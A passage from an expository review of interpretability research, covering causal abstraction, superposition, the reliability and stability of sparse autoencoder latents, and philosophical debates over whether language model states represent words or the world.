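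The first objection has merit. Any direction can be written as the sum of two others, and when a network spreads a feature over several units, some parts of the feature may do nothing on their own. So a direction isn't discredited just because it can be split into an ignored part and a dormant part. Researchers would also have to show that the second part really is dormant on ordinary inputs, which they can measure. In 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features that also pass intervention tests through other directions, which suggests that the problem was not confined to the original examples.

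### When the mapping can be anything

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, not just that it uses one property. In a method called causal abstraction, they look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If the map is right, changing the activations that correspond to a variable should make the network give the answer the algorithm would give if that variable were changed in the same way.

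Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity, in which case passing the test gives no information about the network.

An extreme map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm by doing the algorithm's calculations itself. If every input produces a different activation, the map can look up which input an activation came from and calculate the algorithm's variables from that input. When the researcher changes a variable, the map calculates the algorithm's new answer and chooses an activation that makes the network give that answer. A large probe that memorises its training labels succeeds for much the same reason.

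Requiring a linear map prevents this, but only by assuming that the network encodes the variables linearly. If that assumption is false, a correct hypothesis might fail the test. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance the map's complexity against accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information.

Interventions can still be informative, because the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a small map fitted to some inputs will correctly predict the effects of changes on others. The first Othello probes were nonlinear, but they had only one hidden layer, and researchers trained them to report the board rather than to produce the right moves, so the moves were an independent check. If researchers instead adjust a map until the interventions give the right answers, they have an independent check only if they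 hold back some inputs and some kinds of change for a later test.

### Interventions that give good evidence of use

A convincing intervention tests a prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. For each edit in Othello, the prediction covers the whole set of legal moves, including those that should stay the same. A dormant pathway could easily change an answer from "cat" to "dog", but it is hard to see how one could produce nearly the right set of moves on 1,000 different boards. Li and colleagues also found that, in the network trained on random games, a predicted move depended strongly on the squares that made it legal and usually much less on the others.

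Comparison edits also matter because, without the random removals, BERT would have appeared to rely heavily on grammatical relations, when almost any removal of that size would have ruined its predictions.

A similar experiment could test the map in a language model. Oslo is about three and a half degrees south of Trondheim, and both are in Norway. A researcher could move the activation for Oslo five degrees north along the latitude direction, then ask the model which city is farther north and which has less daylight in December. If the model uses latitude, both answers should change from Trondheim to Oslo, while its answers about Oslo's language and currency should stay the same. If the model only records which country a city is in, the comparison with Trondheim should not change. If its answer about Oslo's language also changed, the edit would have altered more than latitude.

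## Are features found in the network or produced by the method?

The researchers who edited Othello boards knew what to look for, because they had a label for every square. A language model tracks far more properties than anyone could list in advance, so interpretability researchers wanted a method to produce the list. Sparse autoencoders do this, but each latent is part of the autoencoder. It might correspond to a part of the language model or exist only because of how researchers trained the autoencoder.

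### From neurons to directions

Single neurons would be simpler units, and some respond to one recognisable thing, but Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They attributed this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features (here, properties of the input) than it has dimensions, with each feature's direction overlapping a little with the others.

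*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a layer of two units. Suppose red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the other two. To check for a colour, a later unit takes the dot product of the activation and that colour's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. Red alone produces the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for red and −0.5 for the others, so only red's unit has a nonzero output. Red and green together produce (0.5, 0.87), which scores only 0.5 for both. All three together produce (0, 0), the same activation as when no colour is present.

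The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked this with small networks of 20 hidden units. With 20 features, each had its own dimension, but with 40 features, each absent from 60% of the inputs, only about 2% of the features did.

Superposition explains why a single unit can be hard to interpret, and the linear representation hypothesis implies that researchers should look for directions instead. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of a few representations, and they dispute the first.

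### A circle of weekdays

In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found a plane in which the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Describing a point on a circle takes two numbers, so they asked whether the circle was really two simpler features. They count a two-dimensional feature as reducible if its two numbers vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The two numbers for a point on a circle are not independent, since the easternmost point must be halfway between north and south. Their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate which day falls a given number of days after another.

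A circle drawn through the activations for the seven days of the week also includes the points between them, which the model may not use. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by moving an early layer's activation around the circle at a constant speed. The activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if jumping from one day to the next.

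Engels and colleagues found that early and late times of day pull the activation towards the neighbouring day, which would give meaning to the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues found the same pull, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far. Pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. In nearly 33,000 passages of ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The evidence supports the seven positions and their order, but the continuous ring came from the curve researchers fitted.

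### How a sparse autoencoder works

Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train as follows:

1. They run a language model on a large body of text and record the activation x at one layer for each word or fragment.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets negative or small results to zero. This gives a list f with one value for each latent, most of them zero.
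3. A decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds the results, plus another offset, to produce a reconstruction x̂.
4. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce a loss.

In symbols:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Here σ is the step that sets values to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using too many latents. S(f) is often the sum of the values in f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

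Suppose three latents have learned the colour directions above, the offsets are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.1), the encoder's totals are 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so only the red latent is active. The decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, for a loss of 0.21. If the red latent's value were 1.95, the error would rise to 0.0125 but the penalty would fall to 0.195, reducing the loss to 0.2075. Training therefore makes the value slightly too low, which researchers call shrinkage. When Bal corrected the values in a small autoencoder of this type, they rose by 22.5%. TopK, a popular newer design, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input.

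After a second language model describes a latent, researchers can score the description. Ronge and colleagues explain that, in the usual procedure, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The label is therefore based only on what makes the latent fire, not on how the latent affects the model's output.

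In the best-known success, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Ronge and colleagues recount a milder example, in which the model was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Without intervention, it answered "Walk." With a latent for transit infrastructure held at five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge." Many of the latents also responded to the same idea in several languages and in both text and images.

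These directions clearly affect the output in ways that fit their labels. But another set of directions might have done so equally well.

### Six parts or nine combinations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents could use one for each colour and each shape, while an autoencoder with nine could use one for each combination, such as "blue square".

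Both lists can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the nine-part list. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. The six-part list uses both latents at a value of 1, so the values sum to 2. The combined direction has a length of √2, so the nine-part list uses one latent at about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours combinations whenever there are enough latents to represent them, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

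Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. To test for completeness, they used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had lacked some information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Other latents from the larger autoencoders repeated information that the smaller one already had, often in finer detail.

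To test whether latents could be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their existing autoencoders. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

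These pieces may be no more real than the latents they came from. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and GPT-2 might well use "Einstein" as a single unit when it predicts the next word. But the results are evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries would converge on one correct list, which the strong feature hypothesis depends on. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

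### Training the same autoencoder twice

Even with a fixed size, the list depends on chance, because an autoencoder starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle.

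Two autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another autoencoder fired on short groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have found the country-name latent convincing and had no reason to suspect that another run would not produce it.

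The share of latents that reappear across seeds varies widely with the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on a smaller Pythia model with three seeds. When each autoencoder could use 64 latents at a time, 64% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared with both other seeds. The share was 56% at 128 latents and 3% at 256. Most latents at the 256 setting rarely or never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

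An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Distances north and east describe a village's position as well as distances northeast and northwest do, so the choice between the two pairs of axes can be random. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders likewise choose at random between equivalent sets of directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. Of the latents in one run, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

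The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They made 80 features that pointed in general directions and placed 20 more in a single plane. Autoencoders consistently recovered nearly all of the 80 individually. A latent from the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run, because the plane could be divided in many ways. The experiment shows how instability could arise in a language model, but not that every unstable latent arises this way.

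Switching off some of the stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for the unstable latents firing less often. Descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases and meanings, while 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words.

### Similar directions, different effects

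These comparisons treat two latents as the same if they point the same way. But the two could still add that direction on different inputs, because a latent's encoder, rather than its direction, determines when it adds to an activation.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares effects instead. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution and recorded the change δ₁ in the network's output. Separately, Li removed the contribution of the matching latent from another seed and recorded the change δ₂. The error is

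ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

with both sums taken over the same 500 or so images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the second removal has the same effect at half the strength, for example, the pair just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of about 2,560 matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. None passed when Li used a second autoencoder with random directions or shuffled the matches among trained latents. Li also kept every direction in an autoencoder but swapped the encoders among the latents. Each latent then had a perfect match by direction, but no pair passed.

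So some latents are not just products of the random seed, even by this stricter test. But in the best case, nearly a third of the matches failed.

### Networks and directions that learned nothing

A good description of a latent is weaker evidence than it seems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. In a separate prompt, they gave the language model a description and passages with some words marked, and asked whether the marked words were the ones that made the latent fire.

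The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smaller ones. A further control replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks scored above chance because the same word still produces a recognisable pattern each time. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that fires on one word, which is easy to describe.

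Other measurements did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. In the random models, they still responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability also distinguishes the two. When they gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many of the descriptions still scored well.

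In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct number to use at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all of these were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite accounting for about two thirds of the variation.

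They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
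| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity of about 0.02, but a turn of 37° towards a real feature could raise that to about 0.6, so a latent can still learn a good deal. Even so, the comparison shows that these four tests don't distinguish a direction learned freely from one kept near a random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores may be necessary but are not enough.

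### Labels that fail

The label "references to coffee" failed because its latent also fired on "coffin". A latent can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases in an autoencoder with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten new ones with the same property. They didn't give it the label, so a bad label could not affect the result.

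Of 1,347 latents with very good description scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. That share is small, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most latents because they fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened text. Larger autoencoders did worse on average. When people compared 62 of the passages on which a latent had failed to fire with the originals, they rated 79% as indistinguishable in kind, almost the same as the 83% for passages on which the latent did fire.

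The sparsity penalty can cause some of these failures to fire. If one latent fires on mathematics and another on algebra, the autoencoder can lower the penalty by leaving the mathematics latent off whenever the algebra latent is on. Anyone who relied on the mathematics latent to detect mathematics would then miss algebra, although the activation still contains the information and the language model may use it.

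A random sample of text can easily miss a latent's second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one word in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 words has a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case it can't test the label.

A few latents account for much of the activity, so an average that counts every latent equally can look good even when the labels are unreliable for the latents a researcher will meet most often. In the hundreds of autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, typically supplied about 8% of the total activity on a given input, and sometimes over 30%. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

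### A perfect match that never fires

Bal's experiments on small networks show that a latent can closely match a feature's direction without firing when the feature is present. One network had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained autoencoders on its activations and looked for a latent that matched each of the 22 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Bal then removed each matching latent to see whether the feature's effect on the output changed. In a poorly trained autoencoder, removing the latent made no difference for 17 of the 22 matches, because those latents never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, it made no difference for 2.

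Superposition helps explain this. A network can store two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions on one line. A latent that points in the first feature's direction fires only for that feature. But researchers usually ignore the sign when they compare directions, so the latent also counts as a perfect match for the second feature, even though it never fires for it. Changing the latent's value by hand can still move the activation along the line and affect both features. Bal found five such pairs, and in each one the latent could steer a feature that it couldn't detect.

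Keeping the sign in the comparison would expose these false matches, so they are partly a fault of the scoring. Other matches were inert because the latent's value was not among the k largest. For GPT-2, Bal started with 83 concepts and found matches for 7, of which 1 was inert. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate, but the inert one shows that the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

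### Useful without being the true parts

Few researchers now claim that latents are a complete list of a network's parts. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2023 that they didn't believe their latents were completely free of mixed meanings. Paulo and Belrose call latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues say that autoencoders may still be useful tools even if they find no canonical units.

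The more recent defence is that much of the decomposition is stable and that the instability follows a pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new autoencoders from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Lim and colleagues used six measurements from a single run to predict, fairly well, which latents would be stable, so researchers may not always need dozens of runs. When latents from different seeds matched, they also fired on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.9.

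Showing that a latent is useful takes different evidence from showing that it explains how the model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies of language models, separates these two claims. A latent can help control a model even if the explanation of it is wrong. It can also be less useful than a simpler method. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, adding the difference between the average activations for two sets of text scored 84.5, while the same method applied to latents scored 42.3. The two tests used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

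Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's successes using Llama 3.1, with mixed results. They could steer the model with latents, but the outcome depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They conclude that safety researchers should put less weight on interpreting representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what a model does.

### Testing a latent before calling it a part

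A researcher who wants to claim that the coffee latent is part of Llama could start by retraining the autoencoder with several seeds and applying Li's test to the matches. If no match has the same effect, the researcher should check whether the latent lies in a region that does reappear. If it does, the region would be a better candidate for a part of Llama than any one direction in it.

Next, the latent should do better than latents from a network with random weights and from an autoencoder with random directions. To test the label, the researcher needs passages that are about coffee but don't contain the word, and passages about coffins, coffers and tea. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it holds for difficult cases like these. If the label fails, the latent may need only a new one, such as "words containing coff".

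Measuring the effect on the output takes some care, because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In the colour example, it turned (2, 0.1) into (2, 0). Suppose a researcher switches off the red latent and feeds the new reconstruction, (0, 0), back into the network. This removes the 0.1 as well, and any change in the output could be due to that. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latents' contribution to the original activation:

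h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D contains the latents' directions, and z and z′ are the latents' values before and after the edit. The result is (0, 0.1), so the edit has removed only the red part. The researcher should then compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

A latent could pass all of these tests and still belong to only one of several reasonable ways to divide the activations. "Blue square" might be stable, accurately labelled and effective, and so might "blue" and "square". To choose between them, a researcher could find the change in activation that turns a blue circle into a red circle, apply it to the activation for a blue square, and check whether the model reports a red square. If it does, colour is a separate part that the model can combine with different shapes. If the change works only on circles, the list of nine combinations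 describes the model better.

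## What, if anything, are the patterns about?

Identifying a direction in a network's activations and measuring its effects does not settle what the direction represents. It can reappear in every training run, and the network can rely on it, while researchers still disagree about whether it represents dogs or only a certain kind of outline.

### Dogs, horses and outlines

Fodor's disjunction problem applies to any state that responds to more than the thing researchers name it after. Suppose a state in an image classifier activates for dogs and also for horses that look like dogs in poor light. The state might represent dogs, "dog or horse", or just a dog-like outline. Its response to those horses is a mistake only if it represents dogs.

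| Photograph | Does the state fire? | If it means "dog" | If it means "dog or horse" | If it means "dog-like outline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| Horse at dusk | yes | mistake | correct | correct |
| Horse at noon | no | correct | mistake | correct |
| Dog curled up under a blanket | no | mistake | mistake | correct |

If the pattern represents "dog-like outline", it is not mistaken in these cases, but that is a poor reason to accept this reading. Anyone can remove the mistakes from a reading by adding exceptions and extra cases, as in "dog that isn't under a blanket, or horse at dusk".

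Landau and Keren point out that the causes of a state also form a chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image, and the image triggers the state. In a network, the last link before the first layer is a grid of pixel values. The state responds to every link, so correlation can't show whether it represents the dog or the pixels.

Training data can rule out some readings. Suppose the training set included 500 horses at dusk, all labelled "not a dog". Each time the state fired for one and pushed the output towards "dog", training adjusted the weights against that response. The state survived despite its response to horses, so that response can count as an error on a theory like Shea's, which ties content to what training stabilised. If the training set had no horses at dusk, training neither rewarded nor penalised the response to them. If all the dogs in the training set had dog-like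 outlines and nothing else did, training rewarded detecting dogs and detecting dog-like outlines equally, so the training set can't show which of the two the state represents.

New photographs can show whether the state responds to dogs or to their outlines. The photograph of the dog under the blanket shows that the state needs the outline. But someone who thinks the state represents dogs can reply that the outline is only how the network detects them, just as people often recognise a friend by their walk. Changing the state directly doesn't settle the matter either. If a researcher raises its value and the classifier outputs "dog", the later layers use the state to produce that output, but the output is itself just the activation of a unit that people labelled "dog".

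*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, describes a hypothetical network with a vector for horses that sometimes fires for a cow at night. Interpretability researchers usually look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. The horse vector would fail that test and look polysemantic, when in fact the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse. The dialogue suggests asking what training optimised the vector to do.

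A commenter on the dialogue would look at predictions instead. If someone sees a cow at night, expects a flashlight to reveal a horse, and then sees a cow, they have made a mistake. But if they had expected either animal equally, "horse or cow at night" would accurately describe what they thought.

Researchers could try this on a network that fills in hidden parts of photographs. They would cover the head of the horse at dusk and see what the network draws. If it draws a dog's muzzle, but draws a horse's when they suppress the state, the network treats the state as a sign of a dog. If it draws each kind of head about half the time, "dog or horse" is the better reading. A classifier that outputs only a label doesn't predict hidden parts, so its states may have no content more definite than the label. We should expect states to have more definite content in networks that do more with them.

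### Words or the world

A language model never encounters objects directly. Its inputs and outputs are text, and so is nearly all of its training data. A state that is active when the model processes sentences about coconuts could therefore represent coconuts, or the word "coconut" and the words that usually appear near it.

Bender and Koller argued for the second possibility in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow others, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

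Developers train language models to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the models do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference from one to the other the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. It also ignores later training, in which developers optimise models for other things.

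In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in detail that a model's states can refer to the world. They require a state to carry information about the thing it refers to, and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about things they have seen, handled or heard about, so the world affects what they write. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can still think and talk about. Williams doubts that the connection is always strong enough, because people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false.

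The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from any further function it serves by doing so. They argue that training can give a model a further function in two ways.

The first is fine-tuning on human preferences. In a simple version, people choose the more accurate of two answers to the same question. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely and the other less likely, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. This preserves internal states that help produce accurate answers because they carry information about the facts. Since accuracy depends on how the world is, these states can be right or wrong about it. A model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track the facts.

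The second, which they defend more tentatively, is pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. In Othello, players can reach the same position through many orders of moves. A network could memorise what follows each order, but it needs much less capacity if it computes the position and predicts from that. Training therefore favours states that track the position. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this probably happens only in limited domains such as Othello, which has fixed rules and a small set of pieces, unlike ordinary text.

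On this account, giving a network a camera or a body isn't enough to make its states refer to the world. The network CLIP takes in images, but its training rewards it only for matching them with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to anything beyond the images and captions. The same doubt applies to a language model that gives instructions to a robot, if nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds.

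In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what made them refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states refer are separate questions. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states. The reply works, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that, if fine-tuning changes the weights behind a state only slightly, the state can go from representing words to representing the world with hardly any change in what it does.

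### Whose facts does fine-tuning reward?

Human raters choose which of a language model's answers are preferred. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the model's selection history gets its connection to the world from these raters. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks, but a model that gives a false answer is penalized only if a rater notices the error.

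*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses the same kind of theory as Coelho Mollo and Millière to reach a more specific conclusion. It argues that activations in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects those activations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It also argues that, at least for understanding, a system doesn't need states directed at the world to be competent about the world.

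This is clearly right when the raters are wrong. If most raters believe a popular myth, training rewards the model for repeating it. In other cases the raters believe something because it is true, and both the fact and the belief help explain why training kept a state. Choosing between them is like choosing between the dog and the pixels. The belief is closer to the training signal, but if states always represented their closest cause, the frog would represent patterns on its retina rather than flies, and few proponents of such theories accept that.

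Some training doesn't involve human raters. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that developers train on images, language and robot movements together. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot produce a particular outcome. A robot that drops a cup has failed even if everyone believes it succeeded. The argument that fine-tuned models represent only human beliefs therefore doesn't apply to these states.

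### When the capital moves

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) starts from structural correspondences, such as the match between a map and the ground, instead of single correlations. Such matches are easy to find. For example, the distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity could happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the things outside.

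Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that bears on the first requirement. They asked language models for the capital of Poland and found that, in certain layers, the model added a particular vector to the activation. Without that step, it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing China, the answer became "Beijing", and with Somalia it became "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and in others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking. Still, the models seem to use a relation between vectors that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

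But country names and capital names also occur together in text, and the vectors might correspond to that pattern instead. Barenholtz's finding that lists of word vectors contain rough maps makes this a serious possibility.

Williams suggests an experiment to tell the two apart, using countries whose names appear in text most often with a city other than the capital. For example, Nigeria's capital is Abuja, but "Nigeria" may well appear more often with "Lagos".

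1. A researcher edits a layer so that the step from each country to a city matches the real capitals more closely.
2. Separately, the researcher edits the layer so that the step matches the most common word pairs more closely.
3. The researcher compares how much each edit improves the model's performance.

If the first edit helps more, the layer relies on a correspondence with real capitals. What counts as helping depends on the model's training. Williams would check whether a model with only pretraining predicts the next word better, and whether one fine-tuned on human ratings gives truer answers. A model with only pretraining could still use the real capitals as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the right answer and then change it.

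Chen and colleagues have done part of this with two pretrained models. They trained a probe to decode a city's latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams has reservations because Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, though nobody had trained these models to be truthful, and because they didn't try disrupting the activations' match with word statistics, which might have done as much damage or more. The experiment still shows that changing the decoded position can affect a model's answers, which addresses one complaint about linear maps of the world.

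Williams also imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody has retrained the model. Most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model. Whether the model's answer is a mistake depends on the account of content. This table shows the verdict each account implies, though only Williams discusses the case.

| Account | Model with pretraining only | Model fine-tuned for accuracy by human raters |
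|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | A mistake only if pretraining selected states for tracking capitals | A mistake |
| Williams | A success, because "Warsaw" is still the likeliest word | A mistake |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Correct about which words occur together | Correct about what people believe |

The accounts differ on which part of the model's history determines what its patterns are about, but not on anything the model does. No experiment on the model could therefore show whether the right entry in the last column is "mistake" or "correct about what people believe".

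### Swampman, and doing without history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy, called Swampman, would walk and talk like the original but have no evolutionary or personal history. If content depends on history, his brain states aren't about anything, at least at first.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a network got a trained model's weights by chance, its states would have no content, and Shea's theory implies the same. Even brief further training would start to give those states functions, and therefore content.

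They also consider a model that is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as a fine-tuned model. On their account, any content this model gained from pretraining is real, but the states that owe their content to fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model have none in this one. Two states could therefore have identical values and effects, and only one would refer to the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that reference starts to look too thin if it is only a historical chain from a word in the output, back through the training data, to an object that somebody once named.

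*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, drops the appeal to etiological functions, which come from a thing's causal history. Because AI systems are artefacts, the paper instead bases their functions on the people who design, deploy and use them. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

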